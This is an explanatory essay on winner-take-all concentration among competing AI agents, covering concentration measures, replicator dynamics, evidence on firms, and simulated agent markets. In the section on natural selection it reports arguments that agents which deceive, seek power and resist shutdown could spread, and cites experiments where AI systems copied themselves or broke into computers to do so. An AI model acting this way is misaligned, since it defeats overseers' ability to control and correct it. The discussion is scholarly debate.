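# Preventing winner-take-all concentration among competing autonomous AI agents

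## What can become concentrated in a market of AI agents, and how it is measured

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as bidding, buying or selling, without a person approving each step. Agents have begun to compete for paid work. In early 2026, several online marketplaces opened where the freelancers are agents, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and WORQ. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes these sites as similar to Upwork or Fiverr: clients post jobs, agents bid or list their services, and clients choose partly by an agent's record on earlier work.

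The worry about markets of AI agents is that an agent that wins more jobs will earn more and build a longer record, spend its earnings on more computing power or a better model, and then win still more jobs. This could lead to a winner-take-all market, in which one participant has nearly everything, or a winner-take-most market, in which a few participants have most of it. "Participant" can mean several things here.

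When agents bid for coding jobs on one of these sites, sales can become concentrated among agents, gains among their owners, and control among their suppliers. An owner is the person or firm an agent acts for. The owner keeps what the agent earns and may run many agents. A supplier is the company that provides the model or the agent product, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The three kinds of concentration need not move together. If a thousand agents each have 0.1% of sales, the market looks competitive, but if one owner runs them all, that owner has the whole market. If a thousand owners rent them from one supplier, the gains are widely spread, but the supplier can raise everyone's costs or withdraw the model. It is also possible for one agent to win every job while its owner could readily switch to any of five suppliers.

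Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, divide agent suppliers into companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that customise someone else's, such as Harvey and Sierra. Training a model has a high fixed cost, while the cost of running agents depends mostly on how many jobs they do. If agent companies need their own models to succeed, Shahidi and colleagues expect the agent business to become about as concentrated as the model business is now.

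### How agents differ from workers and firms

A good human coder can handle a contract or two at a time and can't be copied, whereas an owner can copy an AI agent for the price of the computing power. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference. Each type of human worker is in fixed supply, while a firm can rent any number of identical AI agents at a constant cost apiece. Human workers' pay depends on their scarcity. In the paper's worked example, a specialist earns 4.15 units in an all-human economy but 2.90 once copies of an average AI arrive, even though every human keeps a job.

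Copying also lets one agent do many jobs at once, so every client can hire the best-rated agent. When the best-rated human freelancer is busy, a client may have to hire the runner-up, who uses that job to build a record. Chiu and colleagues compare the market for agents with software, where copying costs little and a few companies tend to dominate, unlike in markets for cars or furniture. They worry that once an agent has a large lead in reputation, its rivals will get no work from which to improve. In their simulation, this effect was strongest when all the jobs were of one type.

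Agents have no wage floor, whereas people have rent to pay and, in many places, a legal minimum wage. Competition can push an agent's price down to the cost of the computing it uses, and a wealthier owner can bid below that cost for longer than a poorer one.

An owner who improves one AI agent can install the improvement in every copy, whereas what one employee learns reaches colleagues slowly and sometimes not at all. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that this could create a feedback loop in which agents' work yields training data, the data improves all the agents, and the firm's costs fall as it grows. They do not measure this effect.

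All four properties favour size. What normally holds size back is coordination: as a human firm grows, its people spend more time in meetings, lose information in handoffs and drift toward their own goals. Imas and colleagues put this into a formula. In their example, output per worker peaks when the number of workers reaches

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the workers' average ability to coordinate. With c at 0.75, their value for ordinary human specialists, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is 16.5. As c approaches 1 the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. If AI agents cross that line, a single giant AI firm ends up supplying any market with deep enough demand. In a niche market, demand runs out before the gains from scale arrive, and human firms can survive.

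Skill at the work itself does not appear in the formula, so making agents better coders raises a firm's output at every size without changing the best size. In this model, agents that work well together produce a giant firm, but greater skill alone does not. At present, agents mostly don't work well together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who credited coordination among agents with less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs.

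The model does not capture concentration among the suppliers of AI agents. It contains only one kind of agent, which every firm can rent at the same price. A market of countless seven-agent firms, all running copies of that agent, counts as fragmented in the model, even though in practice one company might supply them all.

### Three measures and one small market

Give the ten agents on the coding site these shares of sales: 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, and 5% for each of the other six.

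The simplest measure is the top-four share, the combined share of the four largest participants. Here it is 70%. It does not reflect how those four divide the 70%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. For the ten agents it is 30² + 20² + 2 × 10² + 6 × 5² = 1,650. It runs from near 0, for a crowd of tiny participants, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives the large shares most of the weight: the leading agent has 30% of sales and contributes 900 of the 1,650 points. An equivalent formula shows what drives the index:

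HHI = 10,000 × (1 + V²) / N,

where N is the number of participants and V is the standard deviation of their shares divided by the average share. The HHI rises when participants are few and when they are unequal. For the ten agents V² is 0.65, which again gives 1,650, about the same as six agents of equal size.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality alone, from 0 when all shares are equal to 1 when one participant holds everything. It is the average gap between the shares of two participants drawn at random (the same one may be drawn twice), divided by twice the average share. On the coding site, the average gap is 7.4 percentage points and the average share is 10%, so the Gini coefficient is 7.4 / 20 = 0.37.

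Now suppose one owner runs the two largest agents, every other agent has its own owner, and all the owners rent from two suppliers, one of which supplies the agents that make 70% of sales.

| Level | Participants | Top-four share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 70% | 1,650 | 0.37 |
| Owners | 9 | 75% | 2,850 | 0.46 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 100% | 5,800 | 0.20 |

The Gini coefficient is lowest where the market is most concentrated. If two suppliers each had half the market, the coefficient would be 0, meaning perfect equality, but buyers would have only two suppliers to choose from.

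The opposite mismatch, high inequality with low concentration, matters just as much. If a thousand agents have equal sales, the HHI is 10 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If the best hundred then grow to share 90% of sales equally, while the other nine hundred split the rest, the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.80, which indicates a very unequal market. The HHI rises only to 81, because every agent still has less than 1% of sales. Buyers have little to fear because they can choose among a hundred strong agents, but the owners of the other nine hundred have good reason to complain. Which measure to use depends on whether the concern is harm to buyers or to owners.

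Copying can make a market of agents look less concentrated than it is, a problem that is rare in markets for human labour. If the owner of the 30% agent splits it into thirty accounts with 1% each, the HHI among agents falls from 1,650 to 780, but buyers have gained no real alternative. Counting agents therefore reveals little about concentration unless they are grouped by owner. For some purposes, it is more useful to group them by lineage, so that all agents copied directly or indirectly from one original count together, whoever owns them now.

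An agent's market share also depends on which other sellers the market includes. If human freelancers bid for the same coding jobs and take half the sales, every agent's share halves and the agents' contribution to the HHI falls by three quarters, to about 410 points.

US antitrust authorities use these numbers to judge mergers. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) calls a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the authorities presume a merger illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of it. The merging firms can rebut the presumption. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The authorities raised their thresholds in 2010 and restored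 the earlier ones in 2023.

Those thresholds still apply. In February 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which issued the guidelines jointly with the Justice Department, confirmed that they remained in effect. The department's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* lists them as its guidelines on mergers, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a handbook for lawyers, says they still shape reviews.

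A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. If all ten agents on the coding site had separate owners, a merger of the two owners with 10% each would add 200 points, bring the market to 1,850 and trigger the presumption. A merger of two owners with 5% each would add 50 points and would not trigger it. The presumption also would not apply to an owner who went from 30% to 60% simply by winning more jobs, a kind of growth that copying makes easy.

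### Who has agents, how good, and how many

Market shares measure the outcome of competition. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what people bring to it, along three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent at all, given its price, the law, the language it works in and the skill it requires. Access to a model is not enough, because turning it into a working agent takes more software and expertise. Quality covers an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability and disposition, as well as the outside tools and databases it can use. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. Sharp and colleagues argue that running a hundred agents is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool, and that those agents bargain and bid directly against other people's agents.

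Several weaker agents may beat one stronger agent, especially if they run on different models or have different roles. Near-identical agents working on the same problem tend to duplicate one another's work, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. Copies are therefore most valuable to an owner with many separate jobs to fill.

The paper makes two opposite predictions. In one, agents entrench the firms that are already large. Their private data makes their agents better, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. Large firms can also afford more agents to automate their work and speed up their research. In the other, capable agents become cheap and widely available, so a start-up can run operations that used to require a large staff.

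The evidence does not yet settle which prediction is right. Several studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, which fits the optimistic prediction, but those studies looked at people using tools, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to agents that run whole workflows. The outcome depends largely on what is holding small firms back. Cheap agents remove the obstacle if it is the cost of labour, but they help incumbents at least as much if it is data, customers or access to other companies' systems. Both predictions could also come true at different levels, since many new owners might enter the coding market while all renting from the same supplier.

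### What concentration costs, and what can be said for it

The usual objection to concentration is that buyers with few alternatives pay more, and the few remaining sellers can more easily avoid undercutting one another. Concentration among agents also threatens resilience, because copies of an agent share its flaws and can all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh point out that this holds between firms as well as within them, so agents with a common supplier or lineage can pose this risk even where no owner is large. The political worry is more speculative. Sharp and colleagues suggest that rich actors could use swarms of agents to run influence campaigns or flood public consultations, though wide access would give citizens' groups some of the same powers.

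Still, a high HHI is not proof of harm. Hadfield and Koh note that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not hurt consumers. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a giant AI firm has an entire market but earns no monopoly profit, because the model assumes that a rival will enter whenever entry would be profitable. Entry may be harder in real markets, but where it is that easy, a monopoly share by itself is fairly harmless. If one agent does better work than the rest, forcing clients to spread their jobs across several agents means that some clients get worse code.

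That defence depends on the winner being better at what users want. Markets reward a narrower kind of capability, since a low bid and a good rating can win a job whether or not the code will hold up in two years. Even a superior agent may be a poor substitute for a varied group of agents. Imas and colleagues score a team by the harmonic mean of its average skills, so its weaker skill holds it back. A worker with 9 points in coding and 1 in writing scores 1.8, and so does any number of copies of that worker. A team split equally between such coders and writers with the reverse scores averages 5 points in each skill and scores 5. An AI agent with 4 points in each skill scores 4, which is higher than any of these workers alone but lower than the mixed team.

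## Theory: when selection on capability leaves one winner

An agent that earns a higher return than its rivals and reinvests it grows faster than they do. If nothing interferes, it ends up with the whole market, even if it starts tiny and its advantage is modest. This follows from the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing populations and economists use to model competing firms. The equation relies on strict assumptions, and the outcome changes considerably when they don't hold.

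### The replicator equation

Let Rᵢ be the resources of agent i, meaning anything that lets it take on more work, such as money, computing power or running copies. Suppose these resources grow at a constant rate gᵢ and sales are proportional to them. The agent's market share is then xᵢ = Rᵢ / R, where R is the total for all agents.

That total grows at the rate ḡ = x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + …, an average in which each agent counts in proportion to its share. Since a fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator,

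dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ).

An agent gains share if it grows faster than the average and loses share if it grows slower. Growth common to all agents doesn't change their shares. If a leader's resources grow by 7% a week and its only rival's by 2%, the rival eventually has almost none of the market, even though its resources increase every week.

With two agents, the odds, x₁/x₂, are easier to follow than the shares. The odds grow at rate s = g₁ − g₂, the difference between the two agents' growth rates, so over a time t they grow by a factor of e^(st).

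An agent that starts with 1% of the market and grows 5 percentage points a week faster than its rivals reaches 99% in about three and a half years. The ratio of its share to its rivals' combined share has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9,801) / 0.05 ≈ 184 weeks. The agent goes from 1% to 10% in 48 weeks, from 10% to 90% in another 88, and from 90% to 99% in the last 48. Its share rises by only a twentieth of a percentage point in the first week, so an authority that watched only market shares would see nothing remarkable for most of a year.

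The time this takes depends less on the agent's starting share than on its lead. Starting from 0.1% would add only 46 weeks, while halving the lead would double the total to 368 weeks.

With more than two agents, the same calculation holds for every pair, so the agent with the highest growth rate eventually takes everything, even if the runner-up grows almost as fast. Two agents tied for the highest rate keep their starting ratio.

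As the faster agents gain share, the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the agents' growth rates. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version for separate generations. Mean fitness (the average rate of reproduction) rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, until only the fittest of the original types remains. This kind of selection removes the variation it depends on, and it cannot produce anything better than the best type present at the start.

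The winner here is a type of agent, which need not belong to one owner. If a hundred owners run copies of the fittest agent and sell equal amounts, that type has the whole market, while the HHI among owners is only 100.

### Leads that fade

Three and a half years is a long time for software to stay ahead, because rivals can study the leader's work, hire its developers or rent the same model. Suppose they close the gap at a rate d, so that after a time t the lead has shrunk to s·e^(−dt). The lead summed over all future time is then s/d, so the odds rise by a factor of at most e^(s/d), however long the market runs.

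For the agent that starts with 1% of the market and a lead of 5 points a week, the results are:

| Lead fades each week by | Half-life of the lead | Total rise in odds | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.5% | 139 weeks | × 22,026 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 69 weeks | × 148 | 60% |
| 2% | 35 weeks | × 12 | 11% |
| 5% | 14 weeks | × 2.7 | 2.7% |

Because s/d is in an exponent, modest differences in how fast rivals catch up determine whether an agent becomes a minor player or a monopolist. A winner-take-all forecast therefore depends mainly on how long leads are expected to last, and that estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

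Copying has this effect only if the leader stops adding to its advantage. Suppose the leader gains a tenth of a point each week while rivals close 5% of the gap. The gap then settles at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 points instead of vanishing, and the leader's odds keep doubling every 35 weeks. The feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe, in which agents' work yields data that improves the agents, would therefore matter a great deal if it proved strong. If the lead passes back and forth between rivals, one agent's gains mostly undo another's, though a long run of luck can concentrate a market even among equally capable agents.

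The equation also assumes that every copy is exact. Harris shows that when copying introduces errors, as it does in biology, the fittest type can lose. A very fit type may do worse than a mediocre one if most of its variants fail while nearly all of the mediocre type's variants survive. This result is called survival of the flattest.

The equation fits even less well when AI systems design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. In Harris's model, fitness need not rise and can even fall toward zero, since an AI that does well itself may design poor descendants. Harris recovers the usual result, in which fitness converges on the highest reachable value, by assuming that fitness has an upper bound and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing itself unchanged. Biological organisms can't produce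 locked copies, but an owner can approximate one by keeping an old version of an agent running.

### Niches, limits and newcomers

An agent's lead may shrink as its market share grows, even if no rival copies it. It first takes the jobs it does best, then has to compete for jobs that suit it less well. Suppose its lead is s − kx, where x is its market share, from 0 to 1, and k measures how quickly the suitable work runs out. Growth stops when the lead reaches zero, at x = s/k. If the lead starts at 5 points and shrinks by a tenth of a point for each percentage point of market gained (k = 10), the agent stops at 50%. If k is smaller than s, the lead never reaches zero and the agent still takes the whole market.

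Niches preserve a variety of agents more reliably than they protect buyers. In the extreme case, coding and translation are separate markets, each with its own replicator equation, and one agent may win all the coding while another wins all the translation. If coding is 60% of sales, the HHI across both markets is 5,200, well below the 10,000 of a monopoly, but a client who needs code has only one supplier.

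A limit on job capacity, the number of jobs one agent may carry out at the same time, lets the leader grow as the equation predicts only until it is full. Further clients then go to the runner-up. If no agent can do more than a fifth of the work, at least five agents share the market. But an owner can start another copy of an agent, so the limit does little unless it counts all copies with the same owner or lineage together.

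Newcomers also reduce the leader's share, but ordinary entry does not displace it. Suppose that newcomers take a fraction m of every agent's sales each week and are no better than the leader's existing rivals. The leader's share then settles at 1 − m/s, where s is its lead. With a lead of 5 points and newcomers taking 1% of sales a week, the leader's share is 80%. To hold it to 20%, newcomers would have to take 4% a week, which is a lot of turnover.

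However, a newcomer with a better agent becomes the fast grower, and the old leader shrinks. The market may then have one winner at a time and a new winner every few years. Whether that counts as healthy competition depends on how long each winner stays ahead and on what it can do to prolong its lead.

### When an early lead beats a better product

In the cases discussed so far, an agent leads because of its quality, and its size either makes no difference or is a handicap. Size can also give an agent an advantage, as it does when clients choose by track record. Economists call this increasing returns.

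The simplest model of this concentration is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. The colours stand for two equally good agents and the balls for completed jobs, so each new client picks an agent with a probability equal to its share of past jobs. The red share fluctuates at first and then settles, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In one market in five, one agent ends up with more than 90% of the jobs because of chance differences in who got the early ones.

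Even so, the urn almost never produces a complete monopoly, which takes a stronger preference for experience. If a client's chance of choosing an agent is proportional to the square of the number of jobs that agent has done, one agent eventually wins every new job.

The better agent can then lose. Suppose clients weight each agent by the square of its record, but give the better agent 1.5 times the weight its rival would get for the same record. The better agent's share of jobs tends to rise when it is above 40% and fall when it is below, so the inferior rival is likely to win if it gets slightly more than 60% of the early jobs.

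The economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets of this kind in the 1980s. In his best-known model, published in 1989, two types of buyer arrive in random order. One type prefers product A and the other prefers B, but both also value a product more as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's preference is worth 10 points and each earlier sale of a product adds half a point. While sales are fairly even, everyone buys their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 sales, even those who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. Since buyers arrive in random order, the gap in sales is a random walk, and it takes 441 sales on average for one of the products to gain such a lead. Without the half point per sale, the market would split roughly evenly.

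An agent that would become the best with experience may also never get enough work to improve. Suppose agent A's work is worth 10 points on its first job and gains 1 point for every ten jobs it has done, while agent B's starts at 6 points and gains 3 for every ten jobs. They would be equal after twenty jobs each, and B would be better from then on. But a client who cares only about the present job always chooses A.

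B can still catch up if its owner pays for the early jobs. B could work for free until it drew level, which for an AI agent costs only the computing. But the longer B waits, the more jobs it needs. Once A has done 100 jobs, B needs 47 to catch up, and once A has done 1,000, it needs 347. A wealthy owner can afford this and a newcomer often can't, so the remedy partly replaces an advantage from early experience with one from early wealth.

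Economists disagree about how often inferior products have won this way. The economic historian Paul David offered the QWERTY keyboard as an example in 1985, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the superiority of its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, was poor. In web browsers, an early lead did not last. As Hendrycks (2023) recounts in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Microsoft made some websites depend on Internet Explorer and stopped users from removing it, but people still left when it became slow and unreliable. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as the new leader, Google's Chrome.

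### From Alchian to Metcalfe, and what happened to real firms

Economists reached the replicator equation in stages. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms know too little about the future to maximise their profits, but that the market still selects among them because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones do not. In his account, luck counts as much as skill, and success also spreads by imitation. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed a mechanism for this selection in 1982. Their firms follow routines, which they change by searching for better ones or copying other firms, and the profitable firms invest and expand. Gerald Silverberg and colleagues applied the replicator equation to market shares in 1988. In the 1990s, Stan Metcalfe built a general theory of competition on it. In his theory, firms with below-average costs gain share, and an industry's average cost falls fastest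 where firms' costs differ most, which is Fisher's theorem with costs in place of fitness.

If this is right, productive firms should steadily take over from unproductive ones. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly for the years 2000 to 2007. An industry's productivity can grow because its firms improve or because work moves from less productive firms to more productive ones. In the median industry, nearly all the growth came from firms improving. Movement between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means that workers moved slightly toward the less productive firms.

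The character of particular industries does not easily explain this. In computers and electronics, movement between firms contributed 51% of productivity growth in the UK and −3% in Germany. The more free-market economies, the UK and the US, also did not show stronger selection overall.

Dosi and colleagues also measured how well a firm's productivity predicts its sales growth. In the median industry, productivity explained 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. Earlier work had found less. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi, Bottazzi and others, 2010), a study of French and Italian firms, found that efficient firms had lasting advantages in profit but that the link between efficiency and growth was "much weaker, if at all existent". Dosi and colleagues report that productivity explained only 3% to 5% of the variation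 in that study.

The timing of the effect fits the equation worst of all. A firm whose productivity rises by 10% typically grows about 2 percentage points faster that year. The following year, the higher level brings no further gain, because the effect of last year's productivity is about equal and opposite to that of this year's. Nearly all of productivity's power to predict growth comes from changes in it rather than from its level. In the replicator equation, a firm with a lasting lead grows faster for as long as the lead lasts, but in these data a lasting lead brought a one-time increase in size, which is much closer to what happens when a lead fades.

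In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Despite this large lead, the more productive firms operated alongside the less productive ones and were not taking them over.

The study misses the elimination of the worst performers, which was central for Alchian, because its data do not separate firms that closed from firms that stopped reporting. It also measures productivity as value added per worker, which can rise when a firm raises its prices, and a firm that raises prices is not trying to gain share. However, Dosi and colleagues argue that the most likely statistical errors, such as leaving out a firm's research spending, would make productivity look more important for growth than it is. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. The evidence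 that market selection among human manufacturers is weak seems fairly solid, at least over periods of a few years.

### Would selection be weak among agents too?

That depends on why it is weak among firms. One possible reason is the Penrose effect, named after Edith Penrose, in which a firm that grows quickly becomes less efficient because its managers are busy absorbing new people. Another is that small firms struggle to borrow for expansion. A third is that many owners of efficient firms prefer to take higher profits and stay the same size, which fits Secchi's finding.

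Copying weakens the Penrose effect a great deal. A new copy of an agent doesn't need to be recruited or trained, though it may need to be coordinated with the others, and Imas and colleagues' work suggests that this is still a real obstacle. Finance also limits growth less for an owner who rents computing power by the hour and gets paid by the job, but it still matters where computing power is scarce or growth requires selling below cost. Owners can still choose to stay small, but they have fewer reasons to if they can double output without hiring, borrowing or working longer hours.

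The LessWrong essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone with money gives it to an equally powerful AI with instructions to earn the highest return. It argues that agents that can copy themselves always have enough attention for their investments, so they don't become inefficient at any size. It concludes that the agent whose capital compounds fastest will buy everything worth owning, and that starting capital and luck in the first moments determine which agent that is.

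The argument is strong on the removal of limits on size but weak on the permanent difference in growth rates, which the essay needs but its own assumptions partly remove. If all the agents are equally good, the replicator equation leaves their shares unchanged. The essay explains the difference by early luck and by markets, such as chipmaking, that become nearly impossible to enter, so it depends on increasing returns. But it also has the leader invest in the best market first and then in the next best. Each new investment then earns less than the one before, and the leader's growth should slow toward that of its rivals, as it does with niches. The final conglomerate has many shareholders, so control would be in one place, but the gains might or might not be spread over millions of people.

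The more basic difficulty is that everyone can copy software easily. If copying lets a leader expand five times as fast and its rivals catch up five times as fast, then s and d both rise fivefold, s/d stays the same, and the leader reaches the same final share sooner. Agents produce more concentration than human firms only if the leader can copy its agent more easily than its rivals can imitate that agent.

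That depends on the source of the advantage. If an agent is better because it runs on a better rented model, its rivals can erase the lead the next day by renting the same model. If it is better because of private customer data, a long record of reviews or a good system for coordinating copies, its owner can extend the advantage to a thousand new copies at once, while rivals have to build the equivalent from nothing. In that case, the data on human firms are a poor guide, because those firms could not expand so easily.

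### Does natural selection act on AI systems at all?

The replicator equation comes from biology, and some researchers think AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, bases this claim on three conditions for evolution set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because they differ in goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and the useful ones get copied. These conditions don't require DNA, and a generation of agents could take minutes.

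Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and among states drives the selection of AI agents. A company that tells its agent never to break the law will lose to one that tells its agent not to get caught, because the second agent has more options. Over many generations, agents that deceive, seek power and resist being switched off will spread, whether or not anyone intends it. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish, without implying that the agents have selfish feelings.

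In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denied that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has produced many docile animals because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people choose which AI systems to build, release and discard, the systems are domesticated, and the market rewards whatever buyers and regulators want. Competition made aviation safer, for instance, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines, but those traits come from what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced on their own would be very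 dangerous.

They also argue that in most animals, traits pass only from parent to offspring, so a good trait stays within its own line and that line displaces the others. But companies borrow from one another all the time, so their lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". This is the biological version of the fading lead, with borrowing between lines corresponding to d.

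Hendrycks mentions the same borrowing but draws the opposite lesson, since companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones and the strong designs spread. The two conclusions can both be right, because one is about companies and the other is about designs. When every company copies the best agent, no company pulls ahead, so market share stays dispersed among owners while one design takes over the market. Dispersed ownership eases concerns about prices, but relying on one design makes it more likely that all agents share a flaw.

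The debate resumed in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without them. They doubt that domestication is reassuring, because developers breed AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control, whereas breeding cows for milk does not have that effect. And when a model's weights are public, anyone can copy and alter the model, so no one controls its breeding.

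In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Many farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and dogs, and such variety makes it less likely that one type of AI takes over everywhere. Chess programs have become far better than people without becoming any harder to control. Boudry repeated the argument in a letter to the journal that had published the paper and, for general readers, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

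In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) objected in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders see only how an AI behaves in tests, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to copy themselves, and urged regulation before the danger becomes obvious. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and that the apparent deception in current models serves no interest of the models' own. Boudry nonetheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) complained in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, with some justification, that no one can apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone says how to measure it.

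Boudry and Friederich are more convincing than Hendrycks on whether AI systems are evolving selfishness today. People still decide which models to train and sell, and Hendrycks moves too quickly from selection in general to the blind selection that shaped wild animals. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is weaker for agents that buyers cannot judge well. In Harris's model, people control which AIs get computing power, much as breeders control which animals reproduce. If an AI's success depends partly on fooling those people, selection favours deception along with capability. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of human impressions. People would still have to choose the right task, because selection can also change traits that they don't directly reward, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

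Concentration does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, and it does not require agents to become selfish. The replicator equation requires only that some agents grow faster than others, whether through natural selection or customers' deliberate choices. Deliberate choice can concentrate a population more than natural selection would. Nearly all internationally traded bananas, for example, are one variety, the Cavendish, which growers clone because it ships well and customers like it.

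The proposed remedy for runaway evolution could make concentration worse. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute connected with the *Evolvable AI* paper, Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Whoever held that control would also decide which suppliers could grow and whether newcomers could enter the market.

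## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete

In theory, how concentrated a market of AI agents becomes depends on how long leads last, how varied the work is and how much of it one agent can take on. Since 2023, researchers have studied these conditions in small artificial markets where the sellers are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most of the experiments date from 2026. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from the markets' rules. In one experiment, nearly all the surviving agents descended from a single ancestor, while in another, the two most successful agents each earned only about 15% of all income.

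### Copying the agents that earn most

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment with a market in which 20 AI agents solved arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and each earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. An agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt, and gave the new version to a replacement agent.

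The market had two versions. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word). A third version had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each version ten times for 25 rounds. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan to win. These are the average results:

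| | Wrong answers fined | Tokens charged for | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Original lineages surviving, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The market favored prompts that earned money, even when the answers were wrong. When agents had to pay for the tokens they used, the surviving prompts included instructions to be brief, such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". This model does long multiplication badly unless it writes out the steps, so by the last round nine in ten answers were wrong, yet the agents still got paid. Real clients would eventually notice the errors, at least for work they can check.

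The gap between 93% and 47% doesn't by itself show that charging for tokens concentrates a market more than fining mistakes does, because more agents went bankrupt when they paid for tokens, and each replacement is another chance for a lineage to die out. Agents that faced fines broke even once they got 80% of their answers right. The average agent did better than that, and only about 19 agents per run needed replacing. Agents that paid for tokens broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average agent was still writing 160 at the end, and nearly 50 per run needed replacing.

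The runs without selection are a fairer comparison for the token market because they replaced almost the same number of agents. In those runs, chance alone increased the largest lineage from 5% of the agents to 32%. In the token market, the largest lineage grew to 93%, and selection for brevity accounts for most of the difference.

A lineage's share of the agents is not a market share, because every agent answered every question. No agent could take a client from another, and each of the 20 always supplied a twentieth of the answers. The experiment also does not model who owns the agents, so the winning lineage's agents could belong to many owners or to one.

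It also used one model and one kind of problem. In a pilot, the researchers adjusted the number of agents, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction. They rightly present the study as an example of selection, not as a forecast.

Bankruptcy and copying made the population of agents more varied when the work had several parts. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built societies of agents that solve a problem step by step. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to it bid to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

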